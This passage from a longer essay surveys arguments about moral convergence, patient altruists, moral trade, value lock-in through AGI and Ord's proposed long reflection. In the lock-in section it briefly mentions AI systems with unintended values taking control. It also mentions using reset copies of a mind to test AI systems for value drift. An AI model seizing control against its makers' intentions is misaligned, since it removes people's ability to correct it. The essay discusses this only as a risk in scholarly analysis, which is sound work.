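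If different kinds of beings would not converge, MacAskill expects his own idealised values to be closer to present common sense, and he thinks less is at stake. This weakens the argument from free parameters, which assumes both that anti-realism is true and that people would lose most of what they value if others set a few parameters differently. If anti-realism makes modest, common-sense values more likely, the second assumption becomes less likely.

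### Progress without agreement

When people's idealised values differ, the same social change can be progress relative to one person's values and decline relative to another's. Many slaveholders relied on false beliefs about the people they owned, so abolition may have been an improvement even by their own idealised values. But suppose a slaveholder knows that the people he owns are as capable as he is, and prefers to own them anyway. If his preference would survive reflection, abolition is a loss relative to his idealised values, though an enormous gain relative to those of the people he enslaved.

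An anti-realist could use a standard that counts a change as progress only if nearly everyone would favour it after reflection. People with different values could share this standard, but it depends on who counts as "everyone". Yudkowsky would have his AI start from the wishes of living humans and let those humans decide whether to include chimpanzees. It is hard to say what a fully informed chicken would value, or whether the question even makes sense. By this standard, better treatment of chickens would be progress only if enough humans would care about chickens after reflection.

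She could instead judge every change by her own idealised values. If these include concern for chickens, she can call the end of factory farming progress even if most people would never agree. But then she can't assume that later generations will make the remaining progress just because they are wiser, since they might know exactly what a chicken feels, reason without error, and still not care.

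## Whether those who find the better view will shape the future

Even if most people never come to care about chickens, the few who do might eventually control much of what happens. The AI researcher Paul Christiano gave a reason to expect something like this in *Why might the future be good?* (2013). His argument runs as follows:

1. Anyone who cares about the distant future has a reason to survive and gather resources now, whatever they want the resources for.
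2. Once people can reliably pass on their values, selection will favour patience, so those who care most about the distant future will come to control it.
3. What people want for the distant future is mostly altruistic.
4. After reflection, these wishes would not differ too widely.
5. People with broadly altruistic values will therefore shape the future.

Step 1 contradicts the common belief that evolution rewards selfishness. Suppose one person wants to fill the universe with happy people and another wants to fill it with copies of himself. The altruist can put off creating happy people and expand as fast as her rival. Christiano thinks evolution has favored selfishness in the past because animals rarely plan for distant goals and parents can't copy their values into their children. Charitable foundations have a similar problem, since each new generation of staff pulls them back toward the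 values of the wider population. He expects machine intelligence to remove these limits by letting one generation choose the values of the next.

Patient altruists could eventually own most wealth by saving more than other people. Suppose they own 1 per cent of all wealth now, and their wealth grows by 3 per cent a year while everyone else's grows by 1 per cent. They will own half of all wealth after about 234 years, but only 1.5 per cent after 20 years. Forethought objects that patient people may not have that long if others make the most important decisions soon and those decisions last.

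For step 3, Christiano observes that when people think about the far future, they tend to reason in ways that others would praise. They rarely want to spend much of civilisation's resources on themselves, and their concern tends to widen once their own basic needs are met. He admits he is drawing mostly on academics and intellectuals, who may not be typical.

For step 4, Christiano estimates that a mixture of humanity's long-term values, with successful bargaining, would be worse than his own values by "perhaps a factor of 10, probably not a factor of 1000". If a future guided entirely by his values were worth 100, the mixed one would be worth perhaps 10, and probably more than 0.1. He offers this estimate as a judgement. He finds it encouraging and concludes that avoiding disruptions matters more than changing values. But a future worth a tenth of what was possible is well short of mostly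 great, so someone else could accept the same estimate and conclude that better values would improve the future a great deal.

He also thinks altruists would produce most of the future's value even if they controlled only 1 per cent of its resources. Selfish people have little reason to create large populations or to make sure that later generations enjoy their lives. His conclusion depends on his view that a world with twice as many happy people is twice as good.

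### Fanatics and hesitation

Patient people need not be kind. Crawford (2024), in *Should we expect the future to be good?*, points out that religious extremists, Nazis and Maoists have also cared intensely about the long-term future. He models the competition between such groups with the replicator equation from evolutionary game theory:

dxᵢ/dt = xᵢ(fᵢ − f̄)

Here xᵢ is a group's share of the population, fᵢ is the rate at which the group spreads, and f̄ is the average rate across the population. A group's share grows whenever the group spreads faster than average. If altruists start at 1 per cent and spread at a rate of 1.5 a year, compared with 1 for everyone else, they make up about 60 per cent of the population after ten years.

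Crawford then adds a group of fanatics who start at 0.2 per cent and spread at a rate of 1.8. The table shows the shares his equation gives.

| Time | Patient altruists | Fanatics | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 0.2% | 98.8% |
| 5 | 10% | 9% | 81% |
| 8 | 20% | 44% | 36% |
| 10 | 18% | 71% | 12% |
| 20 | 1% | 99% | under 0.1% |

The altruists beat the impatient majority, as Christiano predicts, and then lose to the fanatics. Crawford doesn't think any real group would keep such an advantage forever. In another version, ten fanatical groups take turns growing quickly. Each spreads at a rate of 2 for a tenth of the time and 0.8 for the rest, an average of 0.92, and altruists who spread at a steady 1.5 overtake them all. The outcome depends on very long-run growth rates, which nobody knows how to estimate.

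The altruists' advantage may also depend on circumstances. Crawford grants that impartial concern for others is more appealing than fanaticism in peaceful and prosperous times, but fanatical movements grow quickly when people are afraid and want to belong to a group. Fanatics can also gain power without many followers if they are willing to use violence. But altruists may be better at cooperating and at working out what will succeed.

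Even if there were no fanatics, Crawford doubts that patient people would prevail. People who care about the distant future have reason to avoid drastic action, because they see how much is at stake and how easily they could be wrong about the consequences or about morality. A politician who thinks only about the next election may rewrite the constitution without such worries, and the effects could last for generations. This objection is weaker if later generations can undo what impatient people do, because patient people would then still have time to gain influence.

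Altruists could also gain power and use it badly. They might build an AI that doesn't share their values, or build one that does and then discover on reflection that those values were wrong. Crawford concludes that there is no principled way to say how likely a good future is. Christiano claimed less certainty than Crawford's criticism suggests. When a commenter asked whether altruistic values would survive the transition to machine intelligence, Christiano put the chance above 50 per cent but below 90.

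### Futures that nobody chose

Competition can defeat good values even if everyone holds them. In *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, Assadi describes an "evolutionary future", in which competition takes the world in a direction that almost nobody would have chosen. His main historical example is farming. Early farmers were worse nourished and sicker than hunter-gatherers, but farming fed more people on the same land. Farmers therefore tended to win fights over territory, and hunter-gatherers had to move, die or farm themselves. Stone Age people had no way to decide together whether to switch to farming.

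Something similar could happen to digital minds that can copy and modify themselves. Those that worked harder, or were more afraid of failing, might displace the rest. If consciousness gave them no economic advantage, they might eventually stop being conscious, and the economy would keep growing with nobody conscious to benefit from it.

Christiano's answer would be that altruists can compete just as hard and pursue their real goals later. In reply to a commenter on his post, he wrote that competitors who can't reason about the future should be weak in the long run, unless they first win an irreversible victory, such as by killing everyone else. But a competitor could reason well about the future and still let its values change. Altruists can keep up with it only if they can preserve their values without becoming much less competitive. The commenter suspected that organisations with stable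 values might be too inefficient to survive. Suppose that checking every new generation of minds for faithful values reduces a group's growth by 1 per cent a year. After 500 years, the group would have less than a hundredth of the resources it could have had.

Assadi describes three conditions that could let people escape these pressures. A world government could ban practices that are profitable but unwanted. Independent states could agree to restrain themselves, as fishers in Alanya, Turkey, did in the 1970s when they assigned fishing spots by lot and enforced the system on their own. Or defence could become so much easier than attack that groups could ignore their rivals. For example, the Andaman Islanders could keep hunting and gathering partly because farmers had no ships that could reach them.

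If an evolutionary future is inevitable without any of these, its probability is at least:

P(no world government) × P(no strong coordination, given no world government) × P(no strong defensive advantage, given neither)

Assadi gives no figures of his own. If the three factors have probabilities of 60, 60 and 50 per cent, the chance of an evolutionary future is 18 per cent. Someone who thinks the factors are equally likely has to put each below about 22 per cent to get a chance below 1 per cent. These figures assume that humanity doesn't first go extinct or lose control to AI.

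Moral convergence would make an evolutionary future less likely, because people who want the same outcome have less reason to compete over it. But competition might change people's values before they converge. In *The Future of Darwinism*, Tomasik (2013) notes that evolution has often produced cooperation too, as when single cells became multicellular organisms, and thinks it is unclear whether competition or deliberate choice will decide the future.

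An evolutionary future could still be good by accident, since competition produced much of what we value in the present world. Preventing such a future could also be dangerous, because a world government strong enough to stop unwanted competition might be strong enough to become a permanent tyranny.

### Whether wealth makes people generous

People may become more altruistic simply because, as they get richer, extra spending on themselves benefits them less. Suppose the benefit a woman gets from spending on herself grows with the logarithm of that spending, so that each doubling adds the same amount, while she values every dollar she gives away equally. She will spend up to some fixed amount on herself and give away the rest. If that amount is $1 million a year, she gives nothing on an income of $50,000, half of an income of $2 million and 99.9 per cent of an income of $1 billion. If she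 cared a thousand times less about others, she would keep the first $1 billion, but she would still give away 99.9 per cent of an income of $1 trillion.

Forethought expects advanced AI to make decision-makers millions or even billions of times richer than people are now, so even weakly altruistic people might eventually satisfy their selfish wants and spend most of their money on others. But some selfish wants may have no limit. A person might think 2,000 years of bliss twice as good as 1,000, or want as many happy copies of himself as possible. Others might collect galaxies "like stamps", or want larger works of art than their rivals have, and so keep wanting more as long as their rivals keep building.

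Even a slight preference for self-interested spending could eliminate giving. If a woman always valued a dollar spent on statues of herself 1 per cent more than a dollar given away, she would give nothing, however rich she became. Ideology could have the same effect. Someone who wants every planet to follow his religion will always have another planet to convert, and may regard the money he spends on this as altruistic.

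Moorhouse and MacAskill test whether wealth makes people generous by looking at billionaires, who together own about $16 trillion. At a real return of 5 per cent, billionaires could spend $800 billion a year without reducing their wealth. Moorhouse and MacAskill estimate that they give about $50 billion a year to philanthropy, or roughly 6 per cent of that income. The share would be about 10 per cent if the return were 3 per cent, and about 4 per cent if the return were 8 per cent.

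One year's giving is also a poor guide to the plans of people who intend to give most of their money later. In 2010 some of the world's richest people signed the Giving Pledge, a promise to donate most of their fortunes. Two advisers to technology donors wrote in Fortune (2026) that follow-through "looks underwhelming". They blame the difficulty of giving away such large sums rather than a lack of generosity, though advisers to such donors may be inclined to think well of their motives.

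The next group of donors could be more generous. According to Asterisk's *What should we do about all this AI money?*, the OpenAI Foundation and donors connected with the AI company Anthropic may have around $400 billion for philanthropy and could spend about 10 per cent of it a year. That would be $40 billion, nearly as much as the estimate for all billionaires, but it depends on the uncertain valuations of two companies. If these donors already cared about giving before they became rich, their generosity would not show that wealth makes people altruistic.

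Moorhouse and MacAskill's evidence is also about rich people in a world where others are poor. As with family size, a change that makes everyone rich might affect behaviour differently. They expect abundance to increase the share of resources that people spend altruistically, but they see no strong reason to think that people will spend most of their resources this way.

### Why people might refuse their own conclusions

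People who become very rich could afford excellent moral advice, but it is unclear whether they would take it. Christiano thinks people mostly endorse the values they would have if they were better informed, and dislike attempts to make hasty values permanent. Moorhouse and MacAskill suspect that most people would reject the idea of reflecting on their values in this way, or dislike the conclusions they reached. Neither side has survey evidence, and both may be partly right. People may approve of reflection because they expect it to confirm what they already believe, and withdraw their approval when it doesn't.

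Many people would probably limit what their advisers could question. Forethought points out that politicians choose advisers who share their outlook and ask them how to act on it, not whether it is mistaken. An environmentalist might tell a superhuman AI to find the best way to preserve wilderness and not to question whether wilderness matters. The AI would make her more effective without making her moral views more accurate. Someone who cares only about himself might never ask a moral question, even if every AI adviser would give the same answer.

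A person who wants above all to do what is right might reasonably refuse moral advice that is in fact correct. Nobody could check an argument that took a superhuman mind the equivalent of a million years to work out, so anyone who accepted its conclusion would mostly be taking it on trust. An adviser clever enough to discover a moral truth could probably also persuade people of a falsehood.

### Moral trade

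If many people refuse to change their views, those with better views may still be able to bargain with them. *Moral Trade* (Ord 2015) defines moral trade as trade made possible by differences in people's moral views. In its first example, Victoria is a vegetarian who cares most about animals, and Paul cares about global poverty but doesn't think animals matter. She agrees to give 1 per cent of her income to fight poverty if he stops eating meat. Each thinks the world is better as a result, although neither has persuaded the other.

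Even direct opponents can trade. If Rebecca plans to give $1,000 to a gun-rights charity and Christopher plans to give $1,000 to a gun-control charity, the donations would roughly cancel out, so they could agree to send the $2,000 to Oxfam instead. The deal can work even if each thinks their own side uses money twice as well as the other. Each would then see the original donations together as worth about $500 to their own cause, so both should accept if they think a dollar to Oxfam does more than a quarter as much good as a dollar to their own cause.

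The possible gains are much larger in Forethought's bargain over galaxies, in which the majority keeps the Milky Way for its familiar utopia and total utilitarians take the rest. Suppose the majority makes up 99 per cent of people and the utilitarians 1 per cent, and each group starts with a proportional share of every galaxy. The bargain would then raise the utilitarians from 1 per cent of what they want to nearly 100 per cent, and the majority from 99 per cent to nearly 100 per cent.

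A small minority with the correct moral view could achieve most of what is valuable by trading with other groups, without convincing anyone else. Trade works best when groups want different places or materials, or when some are more patient or more willing to take risks than others. Two groups can also share resources if one project satisfies both. For example, people who value bliss and people who value wisdom might agree to create beings who are blissful and wise.

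But trading partners need to trust each other. Victoria has to know that Paul isn't secretly eating meat, and that he wouldn't have become a vegetarian anyway. Ord thinks contracts can help with the first problem but not the second. Future AI systems might enforce contracts far more reliably, but people could still pretend to want things to get paid for giving them up. Ord imagines a man who starts eating meat hoping that someone will pay him to stop. Similarly, a majority with no use for distant galaxies could demand a high price for them.

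Moral trade also improves the world only by the standards of the people who take part. Chickens can't bargain, so trade helps them only if someone with resources cares about them. Ord thinks people's moral views probably cluster near the truth, if there is one, so that improving the world by their standards would usually improve it in fact. This assumes much less than full convergence, but still requires moral views to be roughly accurate.

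### When trade fails

Groups gain much less from trade when, like Nora and Omar, they want the same resources for different purposes. If the 99 per cent also wanted every galaxy, to fill with shrines, the utilitarians would have nothing to offer them that they could give up with little loss, and would probably be left with about 1 per cent. The value of the future by utilitarian standards would then depend almost entirely on how much power utilitarians had before bargaining began.

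Moorhouse and MacAskill roughly guess that if 1% of people have altruistic preferences, altruists might make up about 10% of the people who always want more resources. If everyone outside that group sold their claims to distant galaxies, altruists might end up with about a tenth of the galaxies. But that share is enough to achieve a tenth of what is possible only if the altruists agree about what to do with it.

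The timing of a bargain could therefore matter. People who are still short of ordinary comforts might give up distant galaxies for little in return. Once they have every comfort they can use, they may start to want the galaxies too. An early bargain might give the altruistic minority more, but the minority would have had less time to find out which view is correct.

Concentrated power is a further obstacle, because nobody can bargain on behalf of a view that no powerful person holds. If 1 person in 100 holds the correct view and power belongs to ten people chosen at random, the chance that at least one of them holds it is about 10 per cent. With a thousand people, it is over 99.99 per cent. Real rulers are not chosen at random, and those who seize power may be less likely than average to care about others. A majority could also prevent trade by banning what a minority values most. Forethought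 compares this to the way most rich countries now ban MDMA and psychedelic drugs, which a hedonist might consider some of the best goods money can buy.

Threats could do more damage than a failure to trade. Suppose Bob cares about animals and Alice doesn't. Alice could threaten to mistreat many animals unless Bob gives her some of his resources. If he complies, he has less to spend on what he values, and if he refuses, the animals may suffer. Either way, he would probably think the world is worse than if Alice had never existed. People with good values may also be less willing to make threats, so they could lose most of their resources even if nobody carries out a threat.

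Carrying out even a few threats could be disastrous. Suppose a civilisation spends 99 per cent of its resources on good things and 1 per cent on carrying out threats. If each unit of resources spent on threats does 50 times as much harm as a unit spent on good things does good, the future is worth 99 − 50 = 49 out of a possible 100. If it does 100 times as much, the future is worth 99 − 100 = −1, and extinction would have been better. A legal system that reliably prevented threats would avoid this, but Moorhouse and MacAskill are not sure that every group would accept it or that it would last. Groups that expected to gain from threats would have a reason to oppose it.

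## Value lock-in and the proposal of a long reflection

A legal system that prevented threats forever would have to outlast every institution in history. Some customs have lasted a very long time, but their persistence doesn't show that things could have gone differently. People have honoured their dead for tens of thousands of years, and probably would have done so whatever else had happened. By contrast, hundreds of millions of people in the Americas speak Spanish because of who conquered whom in the sixteenth century. This is path dependence but not lock-in, because their descendants may one day speak another language.

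Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2022), in *AGI and Lock-in*, call a feature of the world locked in at a certain time if its long-run fate was quite uncertain before then and is much less uncertain afterwards. Suppose three creeds each have a one in three chance of governing humanity in a million years. If a war raises one creed's chance to 95 per cent, the war has locked that creed in, even if the creed doesn't govern everyone yet. On this definition, lock-in is a strong form of path dependence, with no sharp line between it and weaker forms.

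A stricter definition would require that nobody can change the feature. In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), MacAskill objects that this leaves out rulers who could change their minds at any time but never will. Finnveden and colleagues admit that the looser definition, for its part, covers both a dictator who imposes his first idea forever and a society that would still listen to a new argument but has thought for so long that it is unlikely to change its mind.

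### Why earlier attempts failed

In *What We Owe the Future*, MacAskill illustrates lock-in with two Chinese dynasties. Until 221 BCE, several schools of philosophy competed for influence in rival states. The state of Qin followed the Legalist school, which favored harsh law and central control. Its king then conquered the other states, called himself the First Emperor, and expected his successors to number themselves up to the ten thousandth. In 213 BCE he ordered his officials to burn the books of rival schools.

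He died three years later. According to the historian Sima Qian, his chief minister and a eunuch suppressed his last instructions, forged an order telling his eldest son to commit suicide, and put a younger son on the throne. Rebels had destroyed the dynasty by 206 BCE.

The Han dynasty, which came next, had more success with Confucianism. Emperor Wu made Confucian texts the official curriculum in the second century BCE, and ambitious officials studied them for much of the next two thousand years. But what they learned kept changing. Han scholars added theories about cosmic forces, and from the fourteenth century candidates for office read the classics through Zhu Xi's commentaries, written more than twelve hundred years after Emperor Wu's death. The government abolished the civil service examinations in 1905, after defeats by foreign powers had convinced reformers that China needed a different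 kind of education.

These attempts failed because rulers die, each generation passes on its beliefs imperfectly, and rivals win. Even if each generation passed on 95 per cent of a doctrine unchanged, only about 13 per cent would remain after forty generations.

It is less clear how much the deaths of rulers matter. Finnveden and colleagues cite an analysis in which Anders Sandberg found that abolishing ageing would keep the average dictator in power for only about four more years. But they also cite the economist Bryan Caplan, who thinks succession was by far the biggest source of ideological change in the communist Soviet Union and China. A longer life may help a ruler whose only threat is his successor far more than it helps one who is about to lose a war.

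### Exact copies and loyal machines

*AGI and Lock-in* argues that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do any task at least as well and as cheaply as a person, could remove these limits. Computers can already store information almost perfectly. Suppose a computer keeps nine copies of a digit, each with a 1 in 1,000 chance of corruption each year, and resets all nine to the majority value once a year. The chance of losing the correct digit in a million years is then about 1 in 8 million. This assumes that the copies fail independently, so a worldwide disaster or sabotage would be a greater danger than ordinary decay.

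The meaning of a perfectly preserved text can still change, as two centuries of argument about the US Constitution show. With AGI, people could preserve a mind that understood what the text was supposed to mean. MacAskill compares this to summoning the ghosts of James Madison and Alexander Hamilton whenever the Supreme Court had a difficult case.

The machines carrying out the text would also have to keep following it as they learned about a changing world. Finnveden and colleagues suggest restarting an unaltered copy of the original mind for every important decision, or describing the case to several copies in different ways and letting them vote. Reset copies could also test AI systems that had been working for a long time. A sufficiently cautious institution could even forbid any reasoning that might change its values, though this would rule out most philosophy.

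Such an institution would still need to defeat its enemies. If it began with most of the world's economic and military power, it could build loyal machines that far outnumbered everyone else. It could then watch for anyone who tried to develop weapons of mass destruction, build a rival institution or leave for another star.

Finnveden and colleagues are confident about storage and defence, but less so about preventing values from drifting. They are especially confident that a society could remain stable on Earth for millions of years, because it could stop changing. They think stability for a trillion years is more likely than not to be possible unless aliens intervene. These are claims about what people could do with AGI, not what they will do. The claims also depend on a reliable way to give AI systems the goals their makers intend, which nobody had when *AGI and Lock-in* came out. If people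 build much more powerful AI without such a method, machines with unintended values may take control, and that could also be a lock-in.

### Concentrated power, long lives and space

MacAskill describes several other ways for early choices to have permanent effects. AI could accelerate its own development so quickly that a country with a small lead becomes far more powerful than all the others. Rulers could live indefinitely or copy themselves. In MacAskill's example, Stalin uploads his mind in the 1950s and fills the Politburo, the police and the army with copies of himself.

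Rulers could also design the next generation to agree with them, so a dictatorship would need no secret police. The same technology could stop moral progress in a free society. The physicist Max Planck suggested that science advances as older scientists die and younger ones with better views replace them. If moral progress works the same way, parents who gave their children exactly the prevailing values would end it.

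People might also alter their own minds. A religious zealot could make himself permanently certain of his faith, or a party member could prove her loyalty by making herself unable to abandon the party. Neither would need power over others to do this, but if either later held power for a very long time, no argument could persuade them to use it differently.

Settling space could make an early division of property permanent. If defending a star system is much easier than conquering it, whoever gets there first can keep it. MacAskill thinks a few minutes or hours of the Sun's total energy output would probably be enough to send small spacecraft to every star system in the Milky Way and to all the other galaxies within reach. If so, settlement could begin soon after an industrial boom driven by AI.

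A regime wouldn't need all this technology at the start. MacAskill describes a process he calls "lock-in escape velocity", in which rulers secure ten years in power, use those years to secure twenty more, and use those to secure another forty. If the chance of losing power is 10 per cent in the first period and halves in each later one, the regime has about an 81 per cent chance of lasting indefinitely. If the risk stayed at 10 per cent, the regime would have only about a 12 per cent chance of lasting twenty periods.

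MacAskill estimates that the expected variance in the value of the future will fall by about a third this century. Variance measures how widely the possible outcomes are spread around their average. Suppose the future will be worth either 0 or 100, with equal probability. If we expect this century's events to change the probability of the better outcome from 50 per cent to either 79 or 21 per cent, the expected variance falls by about a third. So he thinks this century could matter enormously and still leave most of the uncertainty unresolved.

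He attributes most of the reduction to causes other than human extinction or an AI takeover. This estimate is a judgement that depends heavily on how soon AGI arrives. In Forethought's *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone*, he puts the chance of an intelligence explosion beginning within ten years at over one in three. If he is roughly right, a civilisation could avoid extinction this century and still lose much of its ability to correct its values.

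### Hanson's doubts

The economist Robin Hanson thinks this kind of lock-in is much less likely. In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In* (2022), he points out that immortality doesn't make values stable. Firms, cities and nations can outlive any of their members, but their values often change greatly. Software doesn't age, but it stops working well as the systems around it change.

These examples weaken arguments that rely on immortality alone. Finnveden and colleagues also rely on being able to restore the original mind and test its successors against it. A company can't bring back its founder to check whether the managers still share his aims. But Hanson's doubt remains reasonable, because nobody has yet kept an intelligent system loyal to a complicated goal for even a century.

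Hanson also sees no good reason to expect one power to take over the world, unless a single AI suddenly becomes far more capable than everyone else combined, which he thinks unlikely. A reader of MacAskill's summary similarly asks why immortal institutions with different values wouldn't fight and evolve. If defence is much easier than attack, these institutions may have nothing to gain from fighting, and no single power has to win. If attack is easier, competition could keep changing values until one side wins.

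Hanson says "forever" isn't really at issue, because even a power that ruled Earth would probably meet competition from aliens in about a billion years. But a billion years of bad government would still be a catastrophe. Finnveden and colleagues count a lock-in as important if it lasts at least millions of years and substantially affects how good the future is.

### Lock-in without agreement

Value lock-in can be likely even if moral convergence is unlikely, although both can end with one set of values dominant. Convergence depends on people changing their minds, while lock-in requires only that the people with power keep the values they have. Ten groups might disagree forever if left alone, but one of them could conquer the other nine, or all ten could settle different stars and each lock in its own values.

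Doubts about convergence also make lock-in more important. Suppose any of the ten groups might win, and whichever wins has an 80 per cent chance of allowing free reflection. If reflection would lead all of them to the same view, then in 80 per cent of cases it makes no difference who wins, but if reflection would leave each group roughly where it started, it always matters who wins. Finnveden and colleagues acknowledge that all institutions willing to pursue philosophy far enough might reach similar conclusions. In that case, only institutions that refused to ask certain questions could lock in very different values.

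### Ord's three stages

Ord's plan is meant to let humanity avoid locking in its mistakes. It has three stages:

1. Reach existential security, meaning that the risk of existential catastrophe is low and stays low.
2. Hold the long reflection, to work out which kind of future would be best.
3. Achieve humanity's potential by building that future.

Security has to last because even small risks add up. The forum post *What is existential security* quotes Ord's example of a risk of 1 per cent per century. If the risk stayed at that level, humanity would survive for another hundred centuries on average. If it fell by a tenth every century, to 0.9 per cent and then 0.81 per cent, humanity would have a better than 90 per cent chance of never suffering an existential catastrophe. A falling risk would protect a free civilisation and a tyranny in the same way.

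Ord guesses that it would be worth spending centuries or more on the long reflection, while MacAskill has suggested ten thousand years and perhaps a million. According to *The Precipice*, each year the expansion of the universe makes about one part in five billion of what we could reach inaccessible. A million years of delay would therefore lose about 0.02 per cent of it, and even a tiny improvement in the final choice could outweigh that loss. But at a steady existential risk of 1 per cent per century, humanity would have almost no chance of surviving a million years, so Ord puts security first.

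People could do more than philosophy during this period. *Quotes about the long reflection* (MichaelA, 2020) collects passages in which Ord compares it to the Renaissance and says that progress in most areas would continue. The aim would be to prevent changes that might prove terrible and irreversible, such as building superintelligent AI or spreading across the galaxy. People could still cure diseases, end poverty and do other things they were already confident were good.

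Ord's ultimate goal is a final answer to the question of which future would be best, but he thinks people could act boldly before reaching it. Before each irreversible step, they would need enough confidence in the broad shape of what they were aiming for. He wants a consensus that people would still accept in a thousand years, not a political settlement that reflects who happens to be powerful.

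MacAskill has said that if well-informed people reflected for so long and still disagreed, he would be more suspicious that there is no correct answer. They might then compromise, with one part of civilisation pursuing art and ordinary flourishing and another pursuing pure bliss. The long reflection could therefore end well without convergence, though people would first have to agree that further argument was unlikely to help.

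### Who would enforce the wait?

A single group could ruin a long reflection by building a dangerous machine or sending out spacecraft while everyone else was still thinking. MichaelA doubts that anyone has a detailed answer to this problem, but he points out that a civilisation with existential security would already have solved similar ones. This is a reason to be more hopeful about any long reflection that begins, but it doesn't make one more likely to begin. In *Reflecting on the Long Reflection*, Stocker asks whether humanity could reach such a period, whether it could sustain one, and whether the process could discover the best future.

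In *‘Long reflection’ is crazy bad idea* (2021), Hanson argues that enforcing a long reflection could be worse than the problem it was supposed to solve. Many small choices can add up, within decades, to changes that would be extremely hard to reverse. Preventing them all for centuries would take a far stronger world government than preventing a few specific disasters such as nuclear war. People would get used to a world that hardly changed and might come to think it ideal. If ending the reflection required a strong consensus, a small group could prolong it forever.

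Ord replies that neither he nor MacAskill proposed to stop all such change. They want to delay only a few radical choices. This makes the plan much less oppressive than the one Hanson describes, but stopping even a few choices everywhere would take a great deal of power. MacAskill calls the need to lock in some institutions and ideas to prevent a more thorough lock-in of values the "lock-in paradox". He suggests, for example, international rules to stop any one country from becoming too populous. Hanson thinks MacAskill underestimates the danger of a central power able to enforce such rules.

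It is hard to design a voting rule for ending the reflection that neither traps people in it nor lets them leave by mistake. Suppose ten blocs vote independently, and each has a 90 per cent chance of supporting a good plan. If all ten must agree, the plan has only a 35 per cent chance of passing, but if seven are enough, it has about a 99 per cent chance. Suppose also that each bloc has a 40 per cent chance of supporting a bad plan. With seven votes needed, the bad plan has only about a 5 per cent chance of passing, but if its supporters can try twenty times, they have about a 68 per cent chance of succeeding at least once.

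*Long reflection*, an entry on the Effective Altruism Forum, gives a related objection to Ord's ordering. Measures that reduce existential risk often also reduce people's options, so it may make no sense to separate security and reflection into two stages. For example, a worldwide surveillance system might prevent anyone from making a deadly virus but also discourage people from defending unpopular moral views.

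Conformity could grow even without surveillance. If one world body funded the research and chose who led it, ambitious people would have a reason to agree with that body. Over thousands of years of peace and trade, isolated communities with different ideas might disappear. The resulting agreement would look like convergence, but it might have little to do with anyone's arguments. Ord is wary of formalising the long reflection because this could increase the risk of getting stuck. A looser process would keep more variety, but it might never reach a conclusion that everyone recognised as final.

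### If advanced AI comes first

Ord has said he imagined the long reflection happening before anyone builds superintelligent AI. If companies or governments build it sooner, AI advisers might do ten thousand years' worth of moral philosophy in a few days. MacAskill has argued that it would still be reckless to tell such a system to work out what is right and then do it. He would prefer AI systems to supply arguments and perhaps new moral experiences, and people to make the judgements, at least at first.

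People may not get that much time to judge. If AI made society change a thousand times faster, a century of upheaval would take about five weeks. Finnveden and colleagues suggest that human leaders in such a world might need much more stable institutions just to survive for a normal lifetime. Once they had built those institutions, they could make them last far longer with little extra effort. Leaders who only wanted to survive the transition could therefore pre-empt the reflection without deciding to.

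The AI researcher Wei Dai thinks more time for reflection would not be enough. His *The Long (Self-)Correction* lists human flaws that could ruin a long reflection, including poor philosophical ability, overconfidence about that ability, the pursuit of status, and a weakness for flattery and plausible arguments. Dai thinks people with these flaws can't safely build or oversee powerful AI. He also doubts that humanity could be secure before correcting most of them, since shared overconfidence might lead people to end the process too early.

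If Dai is right, humanity would have to become wiser to be safe, but gaining that wisdom would itself require a long period of safety. Ord accepts that the reflection may contain traps, but expects them to develop slowly enough for people to notice and avoid them. Bad philosophical ideas usually developed that slowly in the past, but those spread by a highly persuasive superhuman AI may not.

### Why expect wisdom to catch up?

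The forum essay *How I learned to stop worrying and love X-risk* argues that the fear that humanity's power has outgrown its wisdom contradicts the plan to leave the biggest decisions to wiser successors. It suggests that if recent generations have created more and more danger, morality may be getting worse.

The fear and the plan are compatible, because wisdom can grow while power grows faster. Suppose that humanity's power is four times what its wisdom can safely handle, and that wisdom grows by 0.5 per cent a year. If power grows by 3 per cent a year, the gap keeps widening. If people stop increasing the most dangerous kinds of power, wisdom catches up in about 280 years. Nobody can measure wisdom this precisely, but the example shows why a pause could help people who are improving only slowly. Later generations could also be more dangerous without being worse people, because they have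 nuclear weapons, which no medieval king had.

A pause helps only if wisdom grows during it. Ord doubts that wisdom has grown much so far. He is still hopeful because the past three thousand years brought moral and philosophical progress even though very few people had the freedom and education to contribute. But some of that progress may have come from competition between societies or the arrival of new technologies, and a pause might weaken both. Reaching existential security would be good evidence of prudence and cooperation, but it would not show that humanity had become wise enough in every way, since a prudent civilisation could still be indifferent to animals such as chickens.

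### Viatopia and temporary commitments

MacAskill has more recently proposed the idea of viatopia, which a commenter on Dai's post describes as a world that will almost certainly correct its moral errors and then build the future it has come to want. Dai notes that MacAskill applies the idea to the period after superintelligence and treats the long reflection as one version of it. Another version might be a world where power stays divided among groups that keep arguing, experimenting and trading.

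Aiming for a viatopia, a society on course for a very good future, avoids the need to stop AI development for centuries, but we would still need a way to recognise one. People with different moral views may disagree about whether a society qualifies. They might still agree on some features that would help, such as free debate and the ability to reverse mistakes.

One way to keep mistakes reversible is to make commitments temporary. The US Constitution contains both a temporary commitment and one with no end date. It barred Congress from banning the import of enslaved people before 1808, and no amendment could remove this protection early. Congress's ban took effect on 1 January 1808, the first day allowed. The Constitution also forbids any amendment that deprives a state of its equal vote in the Senate without that state's consent. Wyoming still has as many senators as California, which has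 more than sixty times as many people.

The same approach could work for treaties that AI systems enforce. Countries might agree not to settle other stars for fifty years, or to share control of the most powerful computers for twenty. Finnveden and colleagues also suggest that an institution could resist every change except those from approved sources, such as democratic votes or moral reflection.

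An expiry date doesn't guarantee that a commitment will end. In 1842 the British prime minister Robert Peel brought back income tax for three years, and Parliament has kept renewing it ever since. Rulers trying to reach escape velocity could renew their emergency powers in the same way. A temporary treaty would be safer if the machines enforcing it stopped automatically on the agreed date and could restart only if all the parties signed again.

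## How the chance of convergence changes the value of survival

How much a long period of safety is worth depends on what people would do with it. Forethought's *The Basic Case for Better Futures* (2025) expresses this in a formula for the expected value of the long-run future:

E = S × F

Surviving (S) is the probability that nothing before 2100 makes the future practically worthless. Flourishing (F) is the expected value of the future if no such catastrophe happens in this century or later, on a scale where extinction is 0 and a best feasible future is 1. The model assumes that F is above zero, since otherwise survival would not be worth hoping for.

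The formula leaves out everything that happens before 2100 and assumes that nobody alive now can change the chance of surviving later centuries. It also requires a threshold between a bad future and a worthless one, which Forethought sets at a thousandth of the best feasible value. A stable dictatorship worth a twentieth of the best feasible value therefore counts as survival with a poor future, not as a catastrophe.

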